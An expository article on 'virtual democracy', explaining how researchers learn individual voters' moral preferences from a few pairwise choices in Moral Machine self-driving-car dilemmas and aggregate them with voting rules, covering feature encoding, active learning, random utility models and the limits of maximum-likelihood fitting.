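# Learning voters' moral preferences from binary choices and extrapolating them to large sets of cases

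## Why voters cannot be asked about every case

Virtual democracy is a method for automating decisions that people might otherwise settle by a vote. A computer asks each voter a limited number of questions, fits a model of that voter's preferences to the answers, and then has the models vote in the voters' place. Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* that the method is named for these models, which serve as virtual voters. In ordinary voting, they write, the demand on people's time seems unavoidable because people must vote whenever a new dilemma comes up. Researchers have tried virtual democracy on crashes of self-driving cars and on the distribution of donated food.

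*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) begins with a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it hits a wall and kills its three passengers, one of them a young girl. If it swerves, it kills a male athlete and his dog, crossing on a red light. The car can perceive and compute fast enough to make an informed choice, so someone has to decide beforehand how it should choose.

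Moral philosophy offers several ways to decide what the car should do, and they disagree. A consequentialist who counts every human life equally would have it swerve, because three lives outweigh one. Someone who thinks it worse to steer into a pedestrian than to let the crash happen would have it hit the wall. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) identify a weakness in each of the main Western schools. Rules of duty are easy to program but rigid, weighing consequences takes complex calculations that may go wrong, and good character is opaque and needs long training by a standard nobody can state.

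Official guidance settles little more. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) discusses the rules that a German ethics commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids distinctions by personal features such as age, and leaves open whether a car may sacrifice the few to spare the many. In the case of the failed brakes, there are people on both sides, so rule 7 only removes the dog from consideration. Rule 9 excludes the girl's youth but does not settle whether three lives outweigh one.

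Noothigattu and colleagues regard this lack of agreed principles as the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, and they propose to avoid it by aggregating people's opinions. This replaces the question of what is right with what voters prefer, which a computer can at least work on. They would use the vote only as a last resort, when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not decide it.

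### The terms of a vote

Suppose the car has a third option, which is to leave the road for a grass verge where a cyclist is resting. The possible outcomes are now A (hit the wall), B (swerve into the crossing) and C (leave the road). Each outcome is an *alternative*, and a *case* is a finite set of alternatives from which the car must choose exactly one. A voter's *ranking* orders the alternatives from best to worst, and a *preference profile* collects the rankings of all the voters. A *voting rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns the winning alternative, or more than one if there is a tie.

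Here is an invented profile with 19 voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

*Plurality* counts first places only. A has 7, B and C have 6 each, and A wins.

The *Borda count* gives points for every position in a voter's ranking. With m alternatives, a voter gives m − 1 points to her first choice, m − 2 to her second, and so on down to 0 for her last. Here there are three alternatives, so the points are 2, 1 and 0. A gets 16 points, C gets 20, and B wins with 21.

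*Copeland's rule* compares every pair of alternatives and gives a point to the winner of each comparison. B beats A by 12 votes to 7, and C beats both A and B by 10 to 9, so C wins with two points.

So the same 19 people, with not one ranking changed, send the car into the wall, the crossing or the verge depending on the rule. Plurality ignores the fact that 12 of the 19 would rather have B than A. Copeland's rule ignores margins, so C's two wins by a single vote count for more than B's one clear win. With only two alternatives the disagreement goes away, because all three rules then pick whatever the majority prefers. (Noothigattu and colleagues prove that it also goes away under certain models of the electorate, however many alternatives there are.)

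### Counting the questions

Applying any of these rules requires knowing how the voters see the case at hand. There is no time to ask them when a car's brakes have failed, and asking is impractical even when there is plenty of time. In the food donation project of Kahng and colleagues, hundreds of organizations could receive each donation, and details such as their distance from the donor change with every donation. The voters could vote on each one, but this would take too much of their time.

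The other way is to ask in advance. If each voter ranked every alternative the machine might encounter, her ranking for a particular case would be the same list without the alternatives missing from that case. Ten alternatives can form 1,013 different cases of two or more, and one ranking of the ten covers them all.

This is still practical for ten alternatives. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so one voter's ranking can be found with 45 *pairwise comparisons*, questions about which of two alternatives the voter prefers. But there are 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible rankings, and writing the profile without names, as the share of voters who hold each ranking, takes one entry for each. Noothigattu and colleagues had data from 1,303,778 voters. Even if every one of them had ranked all ten alternatives, at least 64% of the entries would be zero.

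Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors crashes with two possible outcomes and asks which they find more acceptable. According to the supplement to the paper by Awad and colleagues, each side has between one and five characters, drawn from 20 types that include a girl, a male doctor, a criminal and a cat. A type can appear more than once, and order doesn't matter. If empty places count as a 21st type, "nobody", every group is a selection of five with repetition. There are 53,130 such selections, one of which is all nobodies, so there are 53,129 possible groups.

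Those groups form 1,411,318,756 pairs. A voter who answered one question a second, without sleeping, would need about 45 years.

A program does not have to ask a voter about every pair. If she prefers A to B and B to C, it can infer that she prefers A to C, as sorting programs do to save work. But in the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the remaining rankings, so ranking ten alternatives takes at least 22 questions and ranking 53,129 groups takes at least about 757,000. At ten seconds per question, one voter would need about nine months of eight-hour days to rank the groups, assuming she never contradicted herself.

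Besides the two groups, the website varies whether the car has to swerve to spare a group, who is inside the car and who is on foot, and what the crossing signal shows. Awad and colleagues estimate that these three factors multiply the number of scenarios by 18, which would raise the 1.4 billion pairs to more than 25 billion. Most of the scenarios that visitors see follow patterns that test one dimension at a time, such as young against old, and even those number about 26 million. The site collected 39.61 million decisions, an average of more than one for each patterned scenario, but someone who completes one session of 13 scenarios has seen only about one in two million of those scenarios.

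Noothigattu and colleagues point out that the possible scenarios are uncountable when a feature such as a passenger's age can take any value on a continuous scale, so no questionnaire could cover them all. Greene and colleagues had already observed more generally that elections usually have many voters and a few candidates, while artificial intelligence often has far more candidates than voters, because the candidates are combinations of features. Chatbots raise the same problem, since the candidates are all the texts a system might write in reply to a question.

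### Where the proposal came from

This approach builds on two position papers. In one, Greene and colleagues asked whether ethical principles could enter a group decision as the preferences of one additional "dummy" agent, and they expected preference aggregation theory to provide some answers. Their own plan relied more on constraints, which exclude or penalize certain actions whatever the group prefers, and they did not suggest learning models of voters.

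Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, came closer by proposing to train a program to generalize from dilemmas that people had labelled with their moral judgments. Because people will disagree, the program's builders might use the values of one person or group, use only the values that everybody shares, or combine different people's values. They could combine them by "letting our models of multiple people's moral values vote" on the options at hand, an idea the paper mentions only briefly, in a parenthesis. Conitzer and colleagues also suggested that combining views may give good results because mistakes peculiar to each person may cancel out. However, voting will not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

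Noothigattu and colleagues turned the parenthesis into a working system with four steps.

1. **Data collection.** Voters compare pairs of alternatives, a few dozen pairs each.
2. **Learning.** From each voter's answers the computer fits a model of her preferences over all possible alternatives, including those she never saw.
3. **Summarization.** The computer combines the individual models into one *summary model*, which approximates the preferences of the whole electorate.
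4. **Aggregation.** When a case comes up, the machine uses the summary model to work out a profile for the alternatives at hand and applies a voting rule to it.

The third step is needed for speed, because a car cannot run 1.3 million models in a split second. Kahng and colleagues had few voters and did not need split-second decisions, so they skipped this step and let the individual models vote, noting that a summary may reduce accuracy considerably. Both versions need the second step. After it, every vote is a prediction, and nearly all the predictions concern alternatives that the voter never compared.

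### What it takes to generalize

An office worker offers a colleague coffee four times in a day. She accepts at nine and ten, and refuses at four and six. Most people would guess that she would also have accepted at eleven, because eleven is close to ten. But her answers fit equally well with a habit of drinking only two cups a day, in which case she would have refused. People who guess that she would have accepted are assuming that she gives similar answers at similar hours, and that assumption doesn't come from her answers. In machine learning, the assumptions that lead a learning method to prefer one generalization over others that fit the same data are called its *inductive bias*. The term is not a criticism, since every method that generalizes has an inductive bias.

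Without some reason to favour one complete list of answers over another, a voter's answers to some of the 45 questions about ten alternatives do not help predict her answers to the rest. For any question she has not answered, the complete lists that agree with her answers so far come in pairs that differ only on that question. Half of the lists therefore contain one answer to it and half contain the other, even if she has answered 44 of the 45 questions.

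One natural reason to exclude some of those lists is consistency. Most of them contain circles, in which the voter prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Excluding lists with circles cuts the number from about 35 trillion to the 3,628,800 that correspond to rankings, and it lets us infer that a voter who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Even this is an inductive bias, an assumption about how people choose, and it is sometimes false. If the voter has never been asked about either of two alternatives, swapping them in any ranking that fits her answers gives another ranking that fits, so each is ranked higher in half of those rankings. Thirteen comparisons can show a voter at most 26 of the 53,129 groups, so consistency alone does not help in choosing between any two of the rest.

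To predict more of a voter's choices, a model needs an assumption about what makes alternatives alike. The usual one is that a voter's utility, the value she places on an alternative, is a weighted sum of the alternative's features. Noothigattu and colleagues use a version of it. So does *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026), which studies groups too large to ask each person more than one or two questions, choosing among too many candidates to list. Under this assumption, a voter's answer about one pair of alternatives gives information about her weights, which apply to every other pair. Suppose the only features are the number of adults and the number of children spared, and a voter would save one child rather than two adults. Her weight for a child must then be more than twice her weight for an adult, so the model can predict, without asking her, that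 she would save any number of children rather than twice as many adults.

Two voters may both accept one extra death to save younger people, yet disagree about accepting two. Their answers to the first question are the same, so a model's prediction for the second depends on an assumption. More answers help, but *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) attributes the low accuracy of individual models on Moral Machine data to having only 13 comparisons per respondent.

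Greene and colleagues warn that simple sums require each feature to contribute independently of the others, and that this often fails in practice. A voter might give children priority only when they cross on a green light, and separate weights for "child" and "green light" cannot express that. The choice of features also carries assumptions. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether it should matter, when two patients need the same kidney, that one of them has made a large donation to medical research. A model without that feature cannot take the donation into account, even if voters think it should matter.

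## Describing cases and choosing which questions to ask

A model that weighs features needs each outcome described as a list of numbers, called its *feature vector*. Noothigattu and colleagues describe each outcome of a Moral Machine crash with 23 numbers. One records whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, and another records whether it is crossing legally, is crossing illegally, or has no signal to obey. Twenty more count the characters of each type, such as pregnant women, male athletes and dogs. The last is the total number of characters.

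### Encoding one crash by hand

In an example from Awad and colleagues, a car that stays on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers: a man, a woman and a boy.

The table describes each outcome by the group that survives. The codes in the first two rows are one possible choice. The first row uses 1 for passengers and 0 for pedestrians, and the second uses 1 for crossing on green, −1 for crossing on red and 0 where no signal applies.

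| Feature | Stay on course (passengers live) | Swerve (pedestrians live) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Signal | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Man | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Woman | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Boy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Elderly man | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Elderly woman | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Each of the 15 other types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If a voter's utility is a weighted sum, only the last column affects her choice. She spares the passengers if her weights for the first five rows add up to more than her weight for an elderly woman plus twice her weight for an elderly man. Her answer therefore gives one inequality between seven weights and no information about the other sixteen. It also does not show which of the seven determined her choice. She may favour the young, or passengers, or she may think that people who cross on red should bear the risk.

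Coding the signal as a single number assumes that crossing on green is better than having no signal by exactly as much as having no signal is better than crossing on red. Using two yes-or-no features instead would remove that restriction but would add one more weight to learn. Including the total number of characters does not let a weighted sum express anything new, since raising its weight by one has the same effect as raising all twenty character weights by one.

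### What the choice of features decides in advance

Whoever chooses the features makes moral decisions before anyone votes. If the features include separate counts for male and female doctors, executives and athletes, a voter's model can weight lives differently by gender and profession. Applying the German rule against distinctions by personal features would merge the eighteen human counts into one.

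Probability and degree of harm, by contrast, cannot affect the result, because no feature represents them. A case in which the car would probably only bruise the three pedestrians gets the same vectors as one in which it would certainly kill them. The website's voting questions also leave these factors out, and every victim in them dies. Awad and colleagues drew icons for injury and for an unknown outcome, but used them only in a part of the site where visitors design their own crashes. Yet they also write that harm is more often possible than inevitable, and that cars will then have to divide the risk among the people on the road.

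Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their choice of features "may be contentious". They ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives, and they call the set of alternatives too coarse because it lacks probabilities and degrees of harm. They reply that at least some of the system's limitations come from its being a proof of concept, not from the approach. This is fair for probability, which is easy to add, although voters would have to answer new questions because none of their answers so far concerns a risk. The reply is less convincing for gender, because the builders of a better prototype would still have to decide whether gender may count, and voters who only compare groups of people never vote on that. Noothigattu and colleagues nearly concede this when they add that choosing features is likely to be a major issue for any approach to ethics that relies on machine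 learning.

Their list also lacks a feature for whether the car swerves. Some voters think it worse to steer into people than to let the car run on, and a model without that feature can only fit their choices using other features. Suppose such a voter sees two women in one lane and two men in the other, with no signals. She leaves the car on its course, which happens to spare the women. The two vectors differ only in the counts of women and men, so her model learns a preference for women. The website assigns the lanes at random, so these errors should tend to cancel out across many voters, but they remain in each voter's model. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024) avoids the problem by encoding Moral Machine crashes with 26 numbers, one of which records whether the car intervenes.

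More features mean more weights to estimate from the same few answers, so some researchers have reduced the number of features. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) starts from 24 numbers, most of them counts of characters, and converts them into 18 more abstract features such as "old", "female" and "doctor". Two elderly men and an elderly woman then score three for "old", and an answer about elderly men also changes the predictions for elderly women, whereas the 23-number encoding gives elderly men and elderly women unrelated weights. The drawback is that being a doctor must add the same value to a man as to a woman.

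Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of description on samples of up to 128 respondents, using each person's first eight answers for fitting and the next five for testing. When one set of weights was used for everybody, the abstract features predicted the test answers better than the character counts. A shorter description can therefore predict more accurately when answers are scarce, even though it can express fewer preferences.

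### What the Moral Machine asked

The 1.3 million voters in Noothigattu and colleagues' data made 18,254,285 comparisons, an average of 14 each, which is very few for estimating 23 weights. They selected themselves by visiting the site. In the larger data set that Awad and colleagues analysed, only 27% of the users who gave demographic information were female (*Reporting Summary*, 2018).

Twelve of the 13 dilemmas in a session each isolate one trade-off between the characters. Awad and colleagues explain that these 12 follow six patterns, with two dilemmas for each pattern.

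| Pattern | Who faces whom | Distinct pairs of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Pets against people | 193,038 |
| Social value | For example, a criminal against a doctor | 58,547 |
| Gender | Female characters against their male counterparts | 791 |
| Age | Younger characters against older ones of the same gender | 461 |
| Fitness | Less fit characters against fitter ones of the same gender | 461 |
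| Number | A group against the same group with extra characters | 1,168,629 |

The thirteenth dilemma is completely random and can set any group against any other. In all the patterns except number, the two groups are the same size. The crash in the first table fits the age pattern, because the man, the woman and the boy can each be paired with an older person of the same gender. For every patterned dilemma, the website also chooses the lanes, the passengers and the signals at random.

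Voters never choose between two groups of passengers, because each case has only one car. When the choice is between two groups of pedestrians at signals, one group has a green light and the other a red, so no voter compares two groups that are both crossing legally.

The sessions also provide little direct evidence of how voters weigh age against numbers. The age pattern compares one child with one adult, and in the number pattern the larger group consists of the same characters as the smaller one plus others, so neither tests whether a voter would save one child rather than two adults. Only the random dilemma can do that, and each session has just one. From the other dilemmas, a model can learn that a voter values both children and adults and values a child more than an adult. It can learn whether she values a child more than twice as much only indirectly, by comparing each with a third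 consideration such as a red light.

Awad and colleagues designed the site to measure how much each factor changes people's decisions on average, and random assignment suits that purpose well. But it is an inefficient way to learn how voters differ, because most voters' answers to six of the 13 dilemmas are easy to guess. Those six set people against pets, more lives against fewer, or the young against the old, and they test the three preferences that the study found to be strongest worldwide.

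The format of the questions may also influence the answers. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, attribute people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally to the "trolley-type" set-up, and report studies with a revised format that challenge that finding. A voter who believes that gender should not matter still has to choose between saving women and saving men. If this explanation is right, asking her more questions of the same kind would make the estimate of her preferences more precise without correcting the error.

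### Picking the next question

The simplest way to question a voter is to draw pairs of alternatives at random. *Active learning* instead uses her answers so far to pick the next pair. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examine two versions. The Bayesian version keeps track of how probable different weights are and asks the question with the largest expected gain in information:

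gain = H(y | x, S) − average over w of H(y | x, w)

Here x is the pair, y is the voter's answer to it, S is the set of her earlier answers, and w stands for her possible weights. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For an answer with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the current uncertainty about her answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the computer knew her weights, because people sometimes answer by chance. The difference is how much her answer should reveal about her weights.

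In this example of one step, which uses invented numbers, a voter values a child 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 times as much as an adult, with each multiple equally likely. She gives the wrong answer by mistake one time in ten. The computer has five questions to choose from.

| Question | Predicted chance of the first option | Uncertainty now | Uncertainty if weights known | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 child or 1 adult | 70% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
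| 1 child or 2 adults | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 1 child or 3 adults | 30% | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 1 child or 4 adults | 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 adult or an identical adult | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The computer asks about one child against two adults, because that question splits the four multiples evenly. If the voter saves the child, the multiples 2.5 and 3.5 rise to 45% each and the other two fall to 5% each. Repeating the calculation then gives one child against three adults as the best next question. Random selection might have chosen the question with four adults, where every multiple predicts the same answer. The formula needs its second term for questions like the one in the last row, where nobody can predict the answer but the answer would reveal nothing about the voter.

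With many features, there are too many pairs to check them all, so at each step Keswani and colleagues draw 1,000 pairs at random, calculate the gain for each, and ask about the pair with the largest gain. Their simpler version of active learning fits a single set of weights to the answers so far. It also draws 1,000 random pairs, but picks the one whose two groups score most nearly equally under those weights. Nearly identical groups also score nearly equally, so this method can waste questions on them that the Bayesian method would avoid.

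### When clever questions do not help

To test the two methods, Keswani and colleagues simulated voters with randomly drawn weights for between 3 and 15 features. They asked each voter between 5 and 50 questions and then checked how often the fitted weights reproduced the voter's choices on 1,000 new pairs, averaging over 50 voters. When the voters had stable preferences, made no mistakes and used a weighted sum, both kinds of active learning beat random questions in every setting.

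They then broke these assumptions one at a time, beginning with stable preferences. Some simulated voters switched partway through to entirely new weights, while others dropped every feature except the one they cared about most. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered well, and even after a complete switch it overtook random questions within 20 further answers on average. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the session, and sometimes worse. The computer had chosen its earlier questions to estimate weights that the voter no longer had, and it kept using those answers to choose new questions.

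Active learning also loses its advantage when the model has the wrong form. Some of the simulated voters followed if-then rules, such as a cut-off at a certain age, but the computer fitted weighted sums. With many features, the Bayesian method was slightly more accurate than random questions after 30 answers, but with few features, both active methods were about as accurate as random questions or less accurate. When the voters used features the computer did not have, accuracy fell and the benefit of choosing questions shrank as more features were missing. The 23-number encoding of the Moral Machine omits whether the car swerves, so it would have this problem with every voter who cares about swerving.

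When noise affected only the final comparison between two utilities, the Bayesian method outperformed random questions even at high noise levels. When noise instead changed the weights from one question to the next, neither active method had an advantage over random questions at almost any noise level.

These results show how active learning can fail, but not how often it would fail with people. Keswani and colleagues say that measuring this will require studies in which people answer both kinds of questions. They suggest fixes, such as giving less weight to a voter's early answers, though most require knowing beforehand what is likely to go wrong. They also propose comparing active learning with a fixed list of questions that were informative about earlier voters. That would be a harder test than random pairs, and a fixed list would be easier to use.

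Another advantage of random questions is that other researchers can reuse the answers. Noothigattu and colleagues, Kim and colleagues and *Democratizing Reward Design* could all describe Moral Machine dilemmas in their own ways because nobody had chosen the questions to suit one model. Answers from active learning depend on the model that selected the questions, and Keswani and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this can make it harder to generalize from them.

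Recent work on question design considers which answers to allow as well as which pairs to show. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) let simulated voters report that they could not decide, which considerably reduced the number of questions Bayesian active learning needed to learn their preferences accurately. In the example above, a voter who cannot choose between one child and two adults probably has a multiple close to two, whereas a forced answer would only show whether it is above or below two.

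Flanigan and Si also propose asking people directly for their priorities, both in their own words and through structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their comparisons. A voter could say at the start that gender should not count and that swerving should. The computer would then have no reason to ask about gender or to attribute her choice of lane to a preference for women. This would give voters some control over the features, although someone would still have to turn their statements into numbers.

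## Fitting a model to one voter's few choices

A typical session on the Moral Machine produces about 14 pairs of feature vectors and a record of which alternative the voter chose from each. The next step is to find weights that account for her choices. If the model assumed that she always picks the alternative with the higher weighted sum, no weights could fit a voter who spares two adults rather than a child in one dilemma and the child rather than two adults in the next. People do contradict themselves like this, so researchers usually add an element of chance to the model.

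### Utility with a random part

In a *random utility model*, a voter's utility for an alternative is a fixed part plus a random part, and she picks the alternative with the higher total. Noothigattu and colleagues describe two such models. In the *Thurstone-Mosteller model*, the random parts are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance ½. In the *Plackett-Luce model*, they follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail.

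A variance of ½ is convenient because the difference between two such random parts then has a variance of 1. The voter therefore picks x over z with probability Φ(μₓ − μ_z), where μ is the fixed part of the utility and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. For example, Φ(0) is 0.50, Φ(1) is 0.84 and Φ(2) is 0.98.

For the fixed part, Noothigattu and colleagues use a weighted sum, μₓ = β·x, where x is the feature vector and β is the voter's own weight vector. This gives

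P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

There is no constant term because it would cancel out in the subtraction.

Suppose a voter's weights are 0.4 for each person and an additional 0.6 for each child. Two adults have the feature vector (2, 0) and score 0.8, while one child has (1, 1) and scores 1.0. The difference between the vectors is (1, −1), so she spares the two adults with probability Φ(0.4 − 0.6) = Φ(−0.2), or about 0.42, and the child with probability about 0.58.

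Under the Plackett-Luce model, with the scale of the Gumbel distribution set to 1, the probability follows a *logistic* curve, 1 / (1 + e^−(μₓ − μ_z)). The same weights now give the two adults a probability of 0.45, which is closer to even because the Gumbel distribution is more spread out. Multiplying the weights by about 1.7 makes the logistic curve almost match the normal one, so the choice of model hardly matters for pairs.

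For longer lists, probabilities are easier to calculate under the Plackett-Luce model, because the probability of a whole ranking is a product of simple fractions. In the example, one child has a 0.42 chance of ranking first among the three options, and two adults then have a 0.60 chance of ranking above one adult. The probability of that whole ranking is therefore 0.42 × 0.60, or about 0.25. Under the Thurstone-Mosteller model, even one ranking's probability may be hard to compute, so Noothigattu and colleagues estimate it by drawing random utilities many times.

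They also warn against reading these probabilities as ratios of value. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, the two utilities differ by 1.28 in the Thurstone-Mosteller model. This does not mean that the young patient is worth nine times as much.

The ratio between the weights describes what the voter values, and because the amount of chance is fixed, their overall size describes how consistently she acts on those values. If both weights in the example double, a child is still worth two and a half adults, but the probability of sparing the two adults falls from 0.42 to 0.34. If the weights are ten times their original size, it falls to 0.02.

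When the scores have independent random parts, the model can predict frequent mistakes on easy questions. With the original weights, the voter spares two adults rather than one with probability Φ(0.4), only 0.66, although few people would hesitate over that choice. The model predicts the same error rate for every pair whose scores differ by 0.4, however obvious the comparison. If her weights varied randomly instead, as in some of the simulations by Keswani and colleagues, she would spare one adult rather than two only when her weight for a person fell below zero.

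### Finding the most likely weights

Noothigattu and colleagues fit each voter's weights by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the weights under which her actual answers are most probable. If she preferred x₁ to z₁ in the first question, x₂ to z₂ in the second, and so on, the probability of all her answers is the product of the separate probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

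L(β) = log Φ(β·(x₁ − z₁)) + log Φ(β·(x₂ − z₂)) + … + log Φ(β·(xₙ − zₙ))

This function is *concave*, meaning that a straight line between two points on its surface never passes above the surface. Any peak is therefore the highest there is, and a program that keeps moving uphill cannot get stuck on a lower one. The concavity comes from log Φ, whose slope falls as its argument rises, from 1.53 at −1 to 0.80 at 0 and 0.29 at 1. Correcting a bad prediction therefore raises the log-likelihood much more than making a good prediction more certain. Each term applies log Φ to a weighted sum of the unknown weights, which keeps it concave, and a sum of concave functions is also concave. Concavity makes it practical to fit separate models for 1.3 million voters.

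But a concave function may have no peak. Suppose a voter has answered three questions. The table shows the probability of her answers under the weights from the example, and under weights two and ten times as large.

| Her answer | Difference | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 | Weights 0.8 and 1.2 | Weights 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 child over 1 adult | (0, 1) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2 adults over 1 adult | (1, 0) | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
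| 1 child over 2 adults | (−1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| All three | | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

As the weights grow, the probability of all three answers rises towards 1 without reaching it, so no finite weights maximize it. Her answers also don't determine the exact ratio of a child's weight to an adult's. The ratio must be more than 2, but 2.1 fits her answers as well as 50 does if the weights are large enough.

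Statisticians call answers like these *separated*. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) use an earlier theorem by Albert and Anderson to explain when the problem arises. A finite maximum exists only if the answers *overlap*, meaning that every set of weights except all zeros gets at least one answer right and at least one wrong. They analyze the logistic curve but note that this condition also applies to the normal curve.

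One contradiction may not be enough to produce an overlap. Suppose the same voter sees the third question again and this time spares the two adults. Weights that make a child worth exactly two adults give each of her conflicting answers a probability of 0.5. As those weights grow without limit, her first two answers become more certain, and the likelihood approaches 0.25 without reaching it. If she also spares one adult rather than one child in a fifth question, the answers overlap, and the likelihood peaks at weights of 0.67 per person and 0.34 more per child.

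### Fourteen answers and 23 features

With 23 features, a single session can easily produce separated answers. The 14 difference vectors may well be *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If so, some set of weights makes β·(x − z) equal to 1 for all 14 questions, and those weights predict every answer the voter gave. For each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible patterns of answers, there are weights that fit it perfectly, so a perfect fit would be possible even if she had tossed a coin each time. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that she uses a weighted sum, or even that she has stable preferences.

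In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how many patterns a weighted sum can fit when there are more questions. Take n difference vectors in d dimensions, and assume that any d of them are linearly independent (or all of them, if there are fewer than d). The number of patterns that some set of weights fits perfectly is

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. When n is no larger than d, this equals 2ⁿ, which is every pattern. The Moral Machine encoding has 22 dimensions rather than 23, because the total number of characters only repeats information from the 20 counts.

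| Questions answered | Share of answer patterns that some weights fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 100% |
| 30 | 99.6% |
| 44 | 50% |
| 60 | about 2% |

These figures are only a guide, since the counts in the crashes are small whole numbers and some differences will not meet Cover's condition.

They also describe a voter who answers at random. A voter with real preferences is easier to fit, so her answers can remain separated as she gives more of them. Candès and Sur calculate the threshold for logistic models with many normally distributed features. When the answers are unrelated to the features, a finite maximum appears at about two answers per feature, as in Cover's result. The more strongly the features determine the answers, the more answers per feature are needed, with no upper limit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) finds a similar threshold for many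 other models of yes-or-no answers.

If a voter follows a weighted sum and never makes a mistake, therefore, no finite weights maximize the likelihood of her answers, however many questions she answers. More answers narrow down the ratios between her weights but don't limit their size. Since the size represents reliability, the fitted model will assign its predictions probabilities close to 1. That may be right for her, but after 14 answers, a model fitted to someone who chose by tossing a coin would assign equally high probabilities.

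This is a problem for Noothigattu and colleagues, who interpret the probabilities in a voter's model as their own confidence about her ranking. They describe fitting the model by plain maximum likelihood, with no penalty on large weights. If a voter's answers are separated, the fitted weights must depend on where the fitting program started and when it stopped. The size of those weights also affects the result when someone averages them with other voters' weights.

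A learner can predict a voter's answers well without knowing her weights. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) show that a learner that cannot choose the questions can still efficiently learn to predict answers to further questions from the same source, provided either that the voter makes no mistakes or that the noise and the data are well behaved. But for many sources of questions, it cannot recover the weights without strong assumptions, even if the voter makes no mistakes. If the learner can choose the questions, it can recover the weights too. Predicting answers to similar questions may be enough for a machine that only encounters crashes like those on the website, but the weights matter more when the cases change.

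Some uncertainty about the weights would remain however many questions a voter answered, because the total is just the sum of the 20 character counts. This doesn't harm the predictions. But the weight for the total doesn't measure how much a voter cares about numbers, because the answers can't determine how to divide the value of a life between the total and the separate counts.

### Learning curves from simulated voters

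To see how many answers the learning step needs, Noothigattu and colleagues simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The main test had 20 voters and ten features. The researchers drew an average weight for each feature at random between −1 and 1, and each voter's weights varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The voters compared random pairs of alternatives, and the Thurstone-Mosteller model generated their answers.

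The researchers then checked whether the fitted models led to the same group decisions as the true ones. For each of 100 new cases with five alternatives, they found the Borda count winner twice, once with the true weights and once with the fitted weights. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times, and also varied the set-up. The table gives the average share of cases in which the two winners matched.

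| Set-up | 30 comparisons per voter | 100 comparisons per voter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 voters, 10 features, 5 alternatives | 84.3% | 92.4% |
| The same with 20 features | 74.6% | 88.2% |
| The same as the first with 40 voters | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| The same as the first with 3 alternatives | 88.8% | 93.5% |

Even the lowest figure is far better than chance, since picking a winner at random from five alternatives would be right 20% of the time. Doubling the number of features lowers accuracy by almost ten percentage points with 30 comparisons and by about four with 100.

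With 30 comparisons per voter, doubling the number of voters raises accuracy by five points, even though each voter's model is fitted to the same number of answers. This is probably because the models' errors partly cancel out when their votes are combined. The table shows only how accurate the group decisions are, and predictions for individual voters could be considerably worse.

The test also favours the method, because the simulated voters follow exactly the kind of model that the researchers fit and are very consistent. By a rough calculation, with ten features the random part reverses only about 6% of their answers, or fewer than two in 30. With so few reversals and ten weights to adjust, many of these voters probably gave separated answers at 30 comparisons. The group decisions were still mostly right, so a vote can work with separated answers if they determine the ratios between the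 weights well enough.

The Moral Machine data have more features than any of these simulations, but only 14 comparisons per voter instead of 30. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not be sufficient for learning truly accurate voter models". They could not run the same test on the real data because nobody knows which alternatives the 1.3 million voters would have chosen as a group.

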